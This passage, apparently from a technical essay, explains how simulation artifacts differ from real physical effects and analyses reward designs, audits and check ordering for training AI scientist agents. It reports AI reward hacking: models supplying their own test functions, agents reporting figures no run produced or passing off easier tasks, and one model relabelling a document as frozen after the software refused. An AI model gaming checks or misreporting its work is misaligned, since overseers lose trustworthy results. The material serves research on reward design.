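with α = 1/4. Without the α term, each of the chain's natural wave patterns, or modes, would keep its own energy forever. The team put all the energy into the longest wave and expected the α term to spread it over all the modes, as equipartition suggests. Instead the energy moved among the first few modes, and after about 157 swings of the longest wave, roughly 97% of it was back where it had started.

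The team also tried other spring laws and saw similar behaviour, which showed that the effect did not depend on one formula. These runs changed the physical model but not the numerical method. Tsingou and James Tuck later ran the chain for much longer. Successive returns became less complete and then more complete again, until almost all the energy came back.

The best support came from a different equation, in which Norman Zabusky and Martin Kruskal replaced the separate masses with a continuous medium in 1965. Waves in this medium broke up into pulses that passed through one another and kept their shapes. From time to time, the pulses reassembled into something close to the original wave. Experimenters have since seen similar returns in water waves and optical fibres.

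Timestep refinement would probably have supported the result too, but only if the agent tested the right quantity. The published run used a timestep h with h² = 1/8, and a central-difference update. In the exact chain, a wave with wavenumber k has a frequency of about k − k³/24, so short waves travel slightly more slowly than long ones. The update changes that frequency to about

k − (1 − h²)·k³/24

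The timestep therefore weakens this spread of speeds, called dispersion, by one eighth. Dispersion helps set the time of the return, so a smaller step should shift that time by several per cent without removing the return. At h = 1, the stability limit of the method even without the α term, the dispersion cancels, which removes the mechanism behind the return. An agent that compared the original run only with runs at larger timesteps could therefore reject a real effect.

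Later studies indicate that such chains do spread their energy evenly, but over enormously longer times than the run covered, so the run did not show that equipartition fails permanently.

### Black holes at the threshold

Matthew Choptuik's discovery of 1993 is harder to replicate because it appears only in a narrow range of conditions. Choptuik simulated a spherical pulse of a massless scalar field, a simple kind of matter described by one number at each point in space. A weak pulse spreads out again, while a strong one collapses into a black hole. If p measures the strength of the pulse and p* is the threshold, the mass of the black hole just above the threshold is roughly

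M = C·(p − p*)^γ

with γ about 0.37. Moving a thousand times closer to the threshold therefore makes the black hole about 13 times lighter, and there is no smallest mass. The constant C depends on the shape of the pulse, but Choptuik found the same γ for every shape. Close to the threshold, the field also repeated the same pattern over and over, each time about 31 times smaller and faster.

In 1996 Rufus Hamadé and John Stewart recovered this result with a new program and different coordinates. Carsten Gundlach solved directly for a field that repeats itself at smaller scales, without simulating a collapse, and obtained γ = 0.374. Michael Reiterer and Eugene Trubowitz later gave a computer-assisted proof that this repeating solution exists.

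Replication with other kinds of matter confirmed the scaling. Andrew Abrahams and Charles Evans found an exponent near 0.37 for gravitational waves, and Evans and Jason Coleman found 0.36 for a gas of radiation. Physicists wondered whether one exponent applied to everything, but more precise calculations showed that it depends on the kind of matter and that the early values were close by coincidence. For gravitational waves, Thomas Baumgarte and colleagues compared three independent codes in 2023 and found no universal pattern.

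An agent could easily fail to replicate even the original case. Resolving one more repetition on a uniform grid requires cells 31 times narrower. The timestep has to shrink with them, so the computing time rises almost a thousandfold for a spherical pulse and nearly a millionfold in three dimensions. Choptuik's program avoided this by adding fine grids only where the field needed them. The pattern would disappear in a second code with a fixed, coarse grid before it repeated once or twice.

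The repeating solution is also unstable. During each repetition, any departure from the exact threshold grows by a factor of e^(3.44/0.374), or about 10,000. Each repetition therefore uses up four decimal digits of p. Double precision allows about four repetitions and single precision fewer than two.

Copying p exactly into another program makes things worse, because numerical error shifts the threshold. Suppose an agent has tuned p to within 10⁻¹² of the threshold in one code, and the threshold in a second code differs by 10⁻⁶. The same p will then produce a black hole about 175 times heavier, or none. To replicate the experiment, the agent must search for the threshold again in the second code and compare the exponents. The same applies to any result that depends on tuning a system close to an instability.

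### Entropy that briefly decreases

The second law of thermodynamics states that the entropy of an isolated system does not decrease. In 1993 Denis Evans, Eddie Cohen and Gary Morriss simulated a fluid of 56 particles under steady shear, with a thermostat removing the heat. On average the fluid produced entropy, as expected, but for short stretches it consumed entropy, as if heat had turned back into organised motion.

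The researchers also had a formula for how often this should happen. Let A be the entropy produced during a stretch, in units of Boltzmann's constant. Then

probability of −A / probability of +A = e^(−A)

A decrease of 1 unit is 37% as likely as an increase of 1 unit. For 10 units the ratio is about 1 in 22,000, and for 100 units it is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

The formula follows from the particles' equations of motion, which work equally well backwards in time. Every path that produces entropy therefore has a reversed path that consumes the same amount. Evans and colleagues' thermostat squeezes a bundle of nearby paths into a range of positions and velocities e^(−A) times the original size. The reversed paths must start in that smaller range, so they are rarer by the same factor.

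This is consistent with the second law in its statistical form. Each pair of outcomes, +A and −A, adds A·(1 − e^(−A)) times the probability of +A to the average, and that contribution is never negative. Nobody can build an engine that runs on the decreases, because nobody can predict which stretches will contain them.

The ratio gives an agent a sharper test than timestep refinement alone. The agent can count increases and decreases of several sizes and check whether the logarithm of their ratio changes in proportion to A. A program that leaks energy would be unlikely to show this proportionality. A solver with built-in damping, such as implicit Euler, could also fail the test, because damping breaks the reversibility that the formula depends on.

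In 2002 Genmiao Wang and colleagues, including Evans, confirmed the effect in a laboratory. They used a laser to drag a latex bead a few thousandths of a millimetre wide through water. Over periods of up to about two seconds, random collisions with water molecules sometimes pushed the bead so that it did work on the laser trap, rather than the trap doing work on the bead. A filter that rejected every simulation with falling entropy would have rejected a correct prediction of this experiment.

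### A real tumble that some engines omit

An engine can also lack the physics behind an effect. For a rigid body that spins freely, Newton's laws give

I·(dω/dt) + ω × (I·ω) = 0

where ω is the angular velocity measured along the body's own axes and I describes how its mass is distributed. The second part is the gyroscopic term. It makes spin about the intermediate axis, the one with the middle moment of inertia, unstable. The cosmonaut Vladimir Dzhanibekov saw a wing nut do this in orbit in 1985, spinning steadily and then repeatedly flipping over.

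Take a body with moments of inertia 1, 2 and 3 in some unit, spinning at 10 radians per second about its middle axis. A small misalignment grows at a rate of

10 × √((2 − 1)(3 − 2) / (1 × 3)) = 5.8 per second

so an error of one part in a thousand becomes large in about 1.2 seconds. If the engine omits the gyroscopic term, dω/dt is zero and the body spins calmly forever.

Engines differ in whether they include the term, and so do versions of the same engine. ODE has a setting that turns it off for a chosen body, which usually improves stability, according to its manual. Bullet has included the term by default since version 2.83, and PhysX 5 offers it as an option on each body. A practical reason to leave it out is that the simplest way of computing it adds energy to bodies that spin fast.

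Suppose an agent found the tumble in MuJoCo, which includes the term, and repeated the experiment in an engine without it. The body would spin steadily in the second engine, even at smaller timesteps. The replication would fail because the second engine doesn't conserve angular momentum. An energy check would miss this error, since energy stays constant there too, but an angular momentum check would catch it. If the body above spins equally about its first two axes, its angular momentum points 18 degrees away from the axis of spin. In the second engine, this direction sweeps around in a circle although nothing is twisting the body.

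### The search for blow-up in an ideal fluid

The Euler equations describe an incompressible fluid without friction. Mathematicians long wanted to know whether a smooth flow can develop a singularity, or "blow up", in a finite time. *Finite-Time Singularity Formation for the Three-Dimensional Euler Equations* (Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu, 2026) states the standard criterion, due to Beale, Kato and Majda, which uses vorticity, a measure of how fast the fluid spins at each point. A smooth flow can break down at time T only if its maximum vorticity, added up over time until T, is infinite. In two dimensions, the fluid carries vorticity around without changing it, so the maximum stays constant and no singularity can form. In three dimensions, the flow can stretch a spinning tube of fluid and make it spin faster.

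In 1993 Robert Kerr simulated two neighbouring tubes that spun in opposite directions. The maximum vorticity seemed to grow in proportion to 1/(T − t), with T at about 18.7 in the units of the simulation. That would be a singularity. But growth of this kind is hard to recognise from a limited run, as a comparison of two formulas shows:

| Time t | 1/(1 − t) | exp(0.4·(e^(2t) − 1)) |
| --- | --- | --- |
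| 0.25 | 1.33 | 1.30 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.99 |
| 0.75 | 4.00 | 4.03 |
| 0.8 | 5.00 | 4.86 |
| 0.9 | 10.0 | 7.54 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 12.1 |
| 1 | Infinite | 12.9 |

The second formula is a double exponential, which grows very fast but stays finite at all times. Until t = 0.8 it differs from the first by less than 3%, so an agent that stopped there could fit either one.

Thomas Hou and Ruo Li repeated Kerr's experiment in 2006 on a grid of 1,536 × 1,024 × 3,072 points and continued to time 19, past the predicted singularity. The flow was still smooth, and as Alpöge and colleagues recount, the maximum vorticity grew no faster than a double exponential. As with the naked singularity of 1991, a finer run that continued longer removed the reason for claiming a singularity, though it did not show that the flow stays smooth forever.

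Hou's next search produced the opposite result. In 2014 Guo Luo and Hou simulated fluid in a cylinder whose top and bottom halves rotate in opposite directions. The vorticity grew fastest in a ring on the cylinder's wall. Their adaptive grid concentrated points near this ring, giving an effective resolution there of about 3 × 10¹² points in each of two directions. The maximum vorticity rose by a factor of 300 million, and the estimated time of the singularity settled at 0.0035056 as the grid became finer.

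This was much stronger evidence than Kerr's. In the table, the two formulas have clearly separated by the time the first reaches 10, and the second is still below 13 when the first reaches 300 million. But a slower formula with other constants might have fitted even this run, and the simulation ended at a finite vorticity. Laín-Sanclemente (2026) makes the general point in *Notes for a seminar on vortex layer cascades* that control reaching only finitely small scales of space and time can prove growth but not blow-up.

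### From a simulation to a proof

In 2022 Jiajie Chen and Hou proved that blow-up occurs in this setting. Quanta Magazine's *Computer Proof ‘Blows Up’ Centuries-Old Fluid Equations* (2022) describes their 177-page proof, which resulted from a decade of research and relied heavily on computers.

A finite calculation can prove an exact statement. For example, 1.414 is an approximate solution of x² = 2, and its square falls short of 2 by 0.000604. Between 1.41 and 1.42, x² rises at a rate of at least 2.82, so an exact solution must lie no more than 0.000604/2.82, or about 0.00021, to the right of 1.414. The proof needs a guaranteed bound on how far the approximation is from satisfying the equation, and a guarantee that a small error in the equation implies a small distance from a true solution.

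For the fluid, the approximate solution is a whole flow. As the fluid nears the singularity, its shape stays almost the same while it shrinks and speeds up. Chen and Hou changed variables to zoom in at the same rate, which turns the approach to the singularity into an endless approach to a fixed profile. A computer found an approximate profile. Let E measure the distance between that profile and the zoomed-in exact flow, and let s be time in the new variables. In simplified form, the proof shows that

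dE/ds ≤ −λE + C·E² + ε

Here λ is the rate at which the flow damps small disturbances, C bounds the effect of larger ones, and ε bounds how far the computed profile is from satisfying the equations. If ε is less than λ²/(4C), the right-hand side is negative when E equals λ/(2C). A flow that starts within that distance of the profile therefore stays within it, and keeps the profile's shape all the way to the singularity.

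Such a proof uses interval arithmetic to compute guaranteed bounds, whereas refinement only estimates the error. The proof also covers every scale of the collapse, because the inequality holds for all later s, whereas Luo and Hou would have needed a new grid for each further stage. Since the proof allows for small disturbances, it shows that the blow-up does not depend on perfectly chosen starting conditions within the class of flows it covers.

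### What the proofs of 2026 add

The wall matters to Chen and Hou's result because the fluid's contact with it may be what causes a singularity to form. Without a wall, the singularity would have to arise from the fluid alone. Charles Fefferman, the mathematician who wrote the official description of the Navier–Stokes prize problem, explained this in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

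In September 2026 Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, with substantial help from AI, proved that an ideal fluid can blow up without a wall when a smooth outside force acts on it. They built on a method by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Tao (2026) explains that the method adds small, localised waves of higher and higher frequency. Each wave amplifies the next but hardly affects the earlier ones. OpenAI's agents proved the version with no force at almost the same time.

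In November, Alpöge and colleagues gave another proof that a singularity can form without a force, for a fluid in a box whose opposite faces connect. Infinitely many waves grow in turn, but the growth periods shorten so quickly that their total length is finite. The fluid's speed stays bounded while the vorticity at the centre becomes infinite, so an agent that tested only whether the speed converged would miss the singularity.

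This kind of blow-up would be very hard to find with a simulator. The wave sizes that Laín-Sanclemente suggests for a related equation imply that wave n has frequency e^(eⁿ). The first four frequencies are then about 15, 1,600, 530 million and 5 × 10²³. A grid 10,000 cells across can represent only the first two waves. Even if the agent made the cells a thousand times narrower, the grid could not represent the third. The peak vorticity might then settle on a finite value, and timestep and grid refinement would both lead the agent to reject a real singularity.

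Rounding would also be a problem, because the flow that amplifies the wanted waves can amplify errors too. Alpöge and colleagues avoid exciting the growing errors by fixing where the fluid particles must end up and working back to the starting velocity. A program that steps forward from a rounded copy of that velocity lacks this protection. The singularity would therefore probably fail all four checks despite being real, and the proof is the only good evidence for it.

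OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that friction does not always prevent blow-up in a fluid, even though it smooths out differences in speed. A viscous fluid that starts at rest, under a smooth force and with finite energy throughout, can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. The singularity is a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches into a thread. About 10,000 AI agents worked in the group that found the proof, and a computer checked a version written in Lean, a language for formal proofs.

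The construction requires the terms for acceleration, pressure, momentum transfer and viscosity to become enormous and cancel almost exactly, leaving only the smooth force. Once the terms are 10¹⁶ times larger than the force, adding them in double precision would leave no correct digits, as with Rump's expression.

Alpöge and Buckmaster went further on 20 November with a 79-page paper on blow-up in a viscous fluid with no outside force. One key step uses a file of numerical data. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported in late November that the pair had not yet released the file. Without it, other mathematicians can follow the argument but cannot repeat that step.

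Lean confirms that each step of a formal proof follows from the last, but a person must still confirm that the theorem in the code is the one that matters. Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argues that the Lean version of OpenAI's proof does not correspond to the written version. If so, the Lean check establishes the formal theorem but does not certify the written argument.

Lean's checker could also contain a bug. Programmers have therefore written its core in several languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that a bug in one version is unlikely to occur in another. Cross-engine replication relies on the same reasoning, and Knight and Leveson's experiment is a reason not to treat the versions as fully independent. But a disagreement between checkers is easier to interpret than one between physics engines,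 because there are no contact settings or timesteps to match. Every version applies the same exact rules of logic to the same text, so if two versions disagree, at least one has a fault.

Real fluids are made of molecules, so a proof of blow-up does not mean that water can reach infinite speed. The singularities also have no immediate practical consequences, according to Quanta Magazine.

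## Could an AI scientist's reward depend on passing the checks?

If the reward depended on passing the checks, an agent would get nothing for a spring that gains energy. But the checks make mistakes, so the agent would also be rewarded for artifacts that pass and get nothing for real effects that fail, such as a tumble that the second engine doesn't reproduce. The harm from those mistakes depends on how the trainer turns check results into a reward.

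### Four designs

The simplest design is a gate, which pays only for a claim that passes every check. Let N be a score for novelty, such as AutoDiscovery's measure of surprise. Let C₁ to C₄ be the results of timestep refinement, higher precision, solver substitution and cross-engine replication, each 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure:

reward = N × C₁ × C₂ × C₃ × C₄

A claim that scores zero on any check earns no reward, however surprising it is, so false rejections accumulate across checks. If each of the four checks independently passes 95% of real effects, only 81% of real effects pass all four.

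The agent also learns little from a gate early in training, when almost every claim scores zero. A graded score gives partial credit, but averaging the four results would give three-quarters of N to an artifact that failed only timestep refinement. The false temperature gap in simulated water might have been such a case, since a second software package reproduced it.

Multiplying N by the fraction of the anomaly that survives the harshest check would be safer. In the spring example, the energy surplus was 170% at the coarsest step, and extrapolating from the three finest runs gives 0.7%, so the agent would receive 0.4% of N. The trainer would have to cap the fraction at 1 and fail any anomaly that keeps growing as the step shrinks.

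A third design, proposed by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, would hold back part of an agent's income from a discovery until an independent laboratory reproduces it. The laboratory would earn a bounty for the work. To discourage agents from confirming each other's false results, the scheme would assign replicators at random, hide the claimant's identity from them and seize a deposit from any agent caught colluding.

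Replication in a simulator may take hours instead of months, but training can update the agent many times in those hours. A reward that waited for replication would then reinforce habits the agent had partly lost. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) tested a way to avoid this delay, using programs whose true score came from running them. A learned model predicted the score so that the agent could be rewarded immediately, and the researchers kept retraining that model on true results for 10% of the outputs. The agent reached about six times the true score of an agent trained with a fixed predictor.

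The fourth design rewards every claim that passes a test that takes little compute, then audits a random sample of those claims with the full set of checks and penalises any that fail.

### When a doubtful claim pays

Suppose an agent receives R for a claim that passes, loses L for one that fails and gets nothing for staying silent. If the claim has probability p of passing, its expected payment is

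p·R − (1 − p)·L

This is positive only if

p > L / (R + L)

Without a penalty, the threshold is zero, so the agent does best by submitting everything. A penalty equal to the reward raises the threshold to 50%, and one four times the reward raises it to 80%. A penalty also gives the agent a reason to run its own checks that take little compute before submitting. But the threshold applies to the probability of passing, not of being right, so an artifact that reliably passes is worth submitting at any penalty.

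Random audits need larger penalties. If the trainer audits a fraction q of claims, and a caught claim receives −L instead of R, a claim that is certain to fail an audit still earns on average

(1 − q)·R − q·L

Submitting a claim that would fail the checks has a positive expected reward until the penalty L reaches R·(1 − q)/q, where q is the fraction of claims audited. That is 19R if the trainer audits one claim in twenty. At exactly that penalty, a claim with probability p of passing has an expected reward of p·R. This is the same as under a gate that checks every claim and has no penalty, but auditing uses a twentieth of the computing time. Individual rewards vary much more under auditing.

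Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, tested audits while training language models on programming problems. The models could cheat by supplying their own test function. A passing answer scored 3.5, an honest failure 0.5 and a caught cheat −2.5. When a random third of passing answers was audited, a cheat scored about 0.67 × 3.5 − 0.33 × 2.5, or 1.5, on average, which was still more than an honest failure. Cheats rose from about a quarter of answers at the start of training to 46 to 56% near the end.

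On a second task, an arithmetic puzzle, Li and colleagues tried a larger penalty, which makes random audits equivalent on average to auditing every passing answer. Cheating fell, but accuracy on new problems ended 6 to 12 points below that of their best method, apparently because the rewards were so noisy.

The best method was to prioritise audits by how strongly training would reinforce a cheat. The model wrote 16 answers to each programming problem, and training reinforced those that scored above the group's average. If only one answer passes, the push towards it is 3.75 in standardised units, compared with 0.56 for each passing answer if twelve pass. Auditing the groups with the fewest passes first brought cheating close to zero within about ten updates, with the same penalty and about half as many audits. For an AI scientist, this would mean first auditing the anomalies that only one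 in sixteen attempts reported.

An audit has to use information that the original test lacks. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) proved in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that a record of what a verifier accepts looks the same whether or not some accepted answers are wrong. Running the same four checks again therefore cannot reveal how often artifacts pass them. To measure that rate, a trainer needs cases with known answers, such as simulations with exact solutions or deliberately planted artifacts.

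### How many paid claims would be genuine

The rate matters because genuine anomalies are rare. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is genuine and genuine effects pass the gate 80% of the time. The table shows results for 100,000 candidates, of which 100 are genuine.

| Artifacts that pass | Genuine claims paid | Artifacts paid | Paid claims that are genuine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 80 | 1,998 | 4% |
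| 1% | 80 | 999 | 7% |
| 0.1% | 80 | 100 | 44% |
| 0.01% | 80 | 10 | 89% |

If the checks stopped 99% of artifacts, 93% of rewards would still go to artifacts. Letting more genuine effects pass would hardly help. Even if all of them passed, the genuine share of rewards would rise only from 7% to 9% at the same artifact pass rate.

Four independent checks would together pass 1% of artifacts if each passed 32%, and 0.01% if each passed 10%. But the checks are not independent, and if 2% of artifacts come from something every run shares, as in the earlier example of correlated engines, the genuine share cannot rise above about 5%.

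The same figures give lower and upper limits for a useful penalty. At a 1% artifact pass rate, a candidate chosen at random passes 1.08% of the time, so a penalty of just over 1% of R gives indiscriminate submission a negative expected reward. Above 4R, the expected reward is negative even for an effect the agent knows is genuine. Between these limits, a larger penalty encourages more careful screening but also discourages the agent from submitting real effects that are hard to verify.

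### What to fix before the run

These pass rates mean little if the agent can choose the test after seeing the results. It could report whichever quantity converged, or stop refining when the numbers looked best. The agent and trainer therefore need to agree on four things before the run.

- The observable, including how to calculate it. For a ball that bounces too high, this could be the highest point of its centre after the first impact, minus its release height.
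- The tolerance: how large the extrapolated effect must be, how wide its error band may be and how closely the engines must agree.
- The refinement path: which timesteps and grids to use, and which settings to convert so that the material stays the same.
- The engines, with their versions and a rule for matching them, including a fresh search for any threshold that the effect depends on.

Criteria written in advance can still be arbitrary. The IdeaHorizon Team's *Research-Native by Construction* (2026) describes a platform for long research projects that once required a numerical threshold for every hypothesis. On a historical question with nothing to measure, the model made up a threshold under which a 20-year gap would count as refutation. The platform now requires a stated source for every threshold. For a simulated anomaly, a trainer could base the tolerance on how much the engines' results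 differ on similar scenes in which nothing unusual happens.

The agent must also be unable to change the plan later. When the platform's software refused to freeze one document, the model saved it again with a label marking it as frozen. The platform now won't start an experiment without a properly frozen plan, and it checks each of the run's settings against that plan.

### Can agents run the checks themselves?

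*SimulCost* (Cao, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five language models choose a numerical setting, such as the number of grid cells or the timestep, in 11 simulators of fluids, solids, heat and plasmas. A choice succeeded if the output was close enough to that of a reference run. On their first guess, the models succeeded in 45 to 62% of tasks, but in only 34 to 50% when the task required high accuracy. With up to ten attempts and feedback after each, they succeeded in 66 to 81%, but used 1.5 to 2.7 times as much computation as trying a series of values in order.

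All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better, but the transcripts show how a convergence claim can go wrong. In one heat simulation, the model had to choose how small the remaining error should be before the solver stopped. It chose 0.1, and the test compared that run with one at 0.01. Both runs stopped after a single iteration and gave identical outputs. Because the difference was zero, the model declared convergence, although the solver had barely started. A gate could catch this by checking that the refined run did more work than the original.

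In another heat simulation, a model tried eight grid spacings and stopped at an error of 0.000307, stating that this met a limit of 0.0003.

A third transcript shows a weakness in the test itself. A model simulating a fluid kept doubling the resolution after the convergence test had passed, which raised the total computation about 15,000-fold. Cao and colleagues class this as a failure to stop, which is right for a task about saving computation. But the differences between successive resolutions were 0.35, 0.21, 0.14, 0.19 and 0.26, and the next comparison returned infinity. The first five were within the allowed tolerance, even though they had begun to grow after the third. Someone testing an anomaly would have needed the extra runs to see that the results were diverging.

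Running a simulation to the end is much easier than producing a number that someone else can confirm. In *Does a completed simulation run mean a usable urban wind result* (2026), Qu, Zhang and colleagues gave an agent 30 tasks on wind around buildings. The agent earned full marks for completing the runs and delivering the required files on 28 tasks. An independent program then recalculated the reported quantities from the raw output, and the agent earned credit for its numbers on only 6. When the researchers added automatic checks that gave the agent feedback as it worked, it earned credit for its numbers on 17 tasks and needed fewer steps.

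Writing a second solver is even harder. In *WorldSolver*, Jiang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) asked newer models to write solvers for 168 scenes involving cloth, fluids, colliding bodies and other systems. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, produced a valid simulation in 82% of cases but scored at least 60 out of 100 in only 41%. If an agent tested its anomaly with a solver it had just written, a failed replication would often mean that the new solver was wrong.

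Repairs can also change the experiment. *Reliability by Architecture* (Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi, 2026) describes an agent that sets up simulations of underground carbon dioxide storage. During development, it once rewrote an input file to remove some warnings and deleted the event that drove the calculation. The simulator then exited without taking a step. The team now limits the agent to small edits and uses ordinary code to check that the required parts remain. In 80 attempts at two flow problems, only one version met the acceptance criteria in all 20 of its simulations, and in that version ordinary code also prepared the complete input.

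These results are one reason for the trainer to run the final checks. The other is that an agent rewarded for passing has an interest in the outcome. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI scientists, describes agents that complete an easier version of a task and present it as the original, or report figures that no run produced.

The agent should therefore submit the scene, random seed, commands and frozen plan, and the trainer should rerun everything in a clean environment. The trainer should also calculate the observable from the raw trajectories with separate code. The trainer should handle the translation into the second engine too, because the agent could otherwise adjust friction or softness until the anomaly reappeared. The agent can still run its own checks while it works, but its reward should not depend on them.

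### Which checks to run first

If the gate stops at the first failure, the order of the checks affects how much compute it uses. Suppose check A uses an amount of compute a and rejects a fraction r of claims, while check B uses b and rejects a fraction s. Running A first uses a + (1 − r)·b on average, and running B first uses b + (1 − s)·a. Running A first uses less if a/r is less than b/s, so the trainer should start with the check that uses less compute per rejection.

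The following costs are in units of the original run, and the rejection rates are invented for illustration.

| Check | Cost | Claims rejected | Cost per rejection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Different solver | 1 | 50% | 2 |
| Two smaller timesteps | 6 | 80% | 7.5 |
| Second engine, with refinement | 7 | 70% | 10 |
| Higher precision | 2 | 10% | 20 |

Checking a claim in this order takes 4.8 runs on average if the rejections are independent. The reverse order takes 10, and running every check takes 16. The trainer should measure each rejection rate among claims that survived the earlier checks, since those claims will be harder to reject.

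Two runs with larger timesteps take little enough compute to use when deciding which claims to examine first. Failing this test should not be enough to reject a claim, because the real effect in the Fermi–Pasta–Ulam–Tsingou chain might have failed it.

Some claims take too much computing to refine in full, particularly when the grid spacing has to shrink along with the timestep. The trainer can test a smaller part of the simulation, such as the single impact where the energy appears. It can also refine a random sample of these claims and penalise failures heavily. If refining a claim takes 273 times as much computing as the original run, auditing one in twenty takes the equivalent of about 14 original runs per claim, on average. If neither is possible, the trainer should not reward the claim, because doing so would teach the agent to prefer simulations that are too large to check.

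A test that uses less compute and has a loose rule may miss large errors. *AI CFD Scientist* (Somasekharan, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) describes a fluid-simulation agent that refines its grid by roughly 5 to 10% and investigates further only if a result changes by more than 5%. If "10%" means cells 1.1 times narrower, a second-order error shrinks by only 17% between the two runs. A result that was wrong by nearly 30% could therefore change by less than 5% and receive no further tests. Halving the cell width would reduce the largest error that could be missed this way to about 7%.

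### What to do with undecided claims

Many claims will neither pass nor fail. The error band may include zero, two engines may give different results with no independent standard to show which is right, or a program may stop early, as in the 1991 collapse simulation. *Research-Native by Construction* describes a checker for mathematical steps that distinguishes "inconclusive" from "failed", because a model that confuses the two rejects correct steps. Taverniers and colleagues' system withholds acceptance after a warning or an incomplete check, but tries a repair only after a definite failure.

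In one test, Somasekharan and colleagues' agent compared four turbulence models on flow behind a step. Its tool for finding where the flow rejoined the wall returned a value with the wrong sign, so the agent reported the fault and declined to rank the models by that measure.

A sound rule would neither reward nor penalise an undecided claim, and would record which further run could settle it. Let p be the probability of a pass, which earns reward R, and f the probability of a failure, which incurs penalty L. Since undecided cases add nothing, submitting a claim has a positive expected reward when p·R is greater than f·L.

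Giving undecided attempts a reward of zero is not always neutral, because some training methods reinforce any attempt that scores above its group's average. If fifteen attempts fail and receive −1 while one is undecided and receives 0, the undecided attempt is 0.94 above average, and training will encourage more like it. The agent could learn to make claims that nobody can check. Leaving undecided attempts out of the comparison avoids this.

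A strict gate without this third outcome would teach an agent to avoid chaotic and unstable systems. Suppose real effects pass 80% of the time in a calm system and 25% in a chaotic one, and the penalty for failing equals the reward, R, for passing. A real effect then earns 0.6R on average in the calm system and loses 0.5R in the chaotic one. If 70% of the chaotic claims counted as undecided and 5% as failures, the average there would rise to 0.2R, but the agent would still earn three times as much in the calm system.

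Increasing R for chaotic systems would close the gap but also lower the threshold for doubtful claims. It may be better for the trainer to choose the system and compare the agent's attempts only with other attempts on the same system, so that the agent gains nothing by moving to an easier one.

### The nearest existing systems

No published system appears to train an AI scientist with a reward that depends on timestep refinement or replication in a second physics engine. Somasekharan and colleagues' agent comes close, but its checks are used to decide which results it may report, not to train it. The agent tests its grid, and a vision model inspects images of the flow. That inspection caught 14 of 16 planted faults that the solver's own checks had missed.

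In *PhysCodeBench*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write physics simulations and scored them with tests that included conservation laws. They could also repeat part of the evaluation in MuJoCo instead of Genesis, the engine used for training. They trained the models on expert-validated examples and on experts' preferences between pairs of programs, so the models earned no reward for passing the physical tests.

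*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest training method. An agent called Faraday had an hour to reproduce a figure from a published paper without seeing it. A second AI system, which could rerun Faraday's code, judged each attempt against hidden criteria. After training, Faraday scored higher than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 60% of test tasks from scientific fields outside its training set. This suggests that rewarding an agent based on careful checks of whole research projects can work in practice.

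Faraday's reward was a graded score, the average of five marks for qualities such as the figure's resemblance to the original and whether the experiment tested what the paper described. An attempt with zero for the experiment and full marks for the other four would have scored 80%, whereas a gate would have given it zero. The judge could also use the original figure as an outside standard, which a trainer would not have for a new anomaly.

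## What changes when the agent is trained against the checks?

Developers usually measure a check's false pass rate on accidental errors, which were not selected for their ability to pass. That rate becomes outdated if the agent's reward depends on the checks. The agent tries far more candidates than a human researcher would, and each update makes it more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward, including errors that passed.

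### Many candidates and a changing mix

Suppose each artifact has a 1% chance of passing every check. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of 500 artifacts passes is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ = 99.3%

and on average five will pass. To bring that probability down to 5%, the checks could let through only one artifact in 10,000. In practice, many of the 500 may be variants of one another, which tend to pass or fail together. The average is still five, but it then comes from many batches with no false passes and a few with a great many.

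Even an agent that learned nothing would produce these false passes, but training can also raise the false pass rate. If 99% of the agent's artifacts are ordinary ones that pass 0.5% of the time, and 1% are persistent ones that pass half the time, the overall false pass rate is about 1%, but half of the artifacts that pass are persistent. The table shows how the rate changes if each new batch has the same mix as the artifacts that passed in the previous batch.

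| Rounds of selection | Persistent share of artifacts | Overall false pass rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 99% | 50% |

Each round raises the average of θ, an artifact's probability of passing, by the variance of θ divided by its average, although no single artifact becomes more likely to pass. In Eckhardt and Lee's formula, the same variance makes separately built engines fail together.

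This is a case of the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives for reinforcement learning. For any trait visible in an output, the change in its average level equals the covariance between the trait and the factor by which an update multiplies the output's probability. A trait can therefore become more common even if it isn't part of the reward. Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic, put a suggested answer in each prompt and rewarded only correct answers. When the suggestions were right at least half the time, the model ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. Similarly, if claims about very thin objects pass the checks more often, an AI scientist could come to favour such objects without being rewarded for choosing them.

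Real training takes smaller steps than the table does. If each update multiplies the odds of a persistent artifact by 1.05, the persistent share takes about 94 updates to rise from 1% to 50%, and is only 9% after half of those updates. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a behaviour's growth depends on how common it is at the start and how much advantage the reward gives it. An equation of this kind, fitted to one run, predicted the gains in each part of the reward across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79. The starting rate alone is not enough to predict this growth. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) found that the point at which cheating took over in coding tasks varied substantially between training recipes and between repeated runs.

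A developer therefore has to keep auditing samples of the agent's own passing claims, using evidence that the checks did not use. Retesting the checks on a fixed set of planted artifacts will not reveal the change from training, because the checks still catch those artifacts as often as before.

### Where selection leads

An artifact that disappears at a smaller timestep earns no reward, so training moves the agent towards artifacts that persist. Some persist because the simulation converges to a wrong limit, as with the shock front that never moves. Others come from a simplification that every engine shares, such as the collision rule that gives a falling rod extra energy. If the trainer rewards claims about scenes too large to refine, training also moves the agent towards those scenes.

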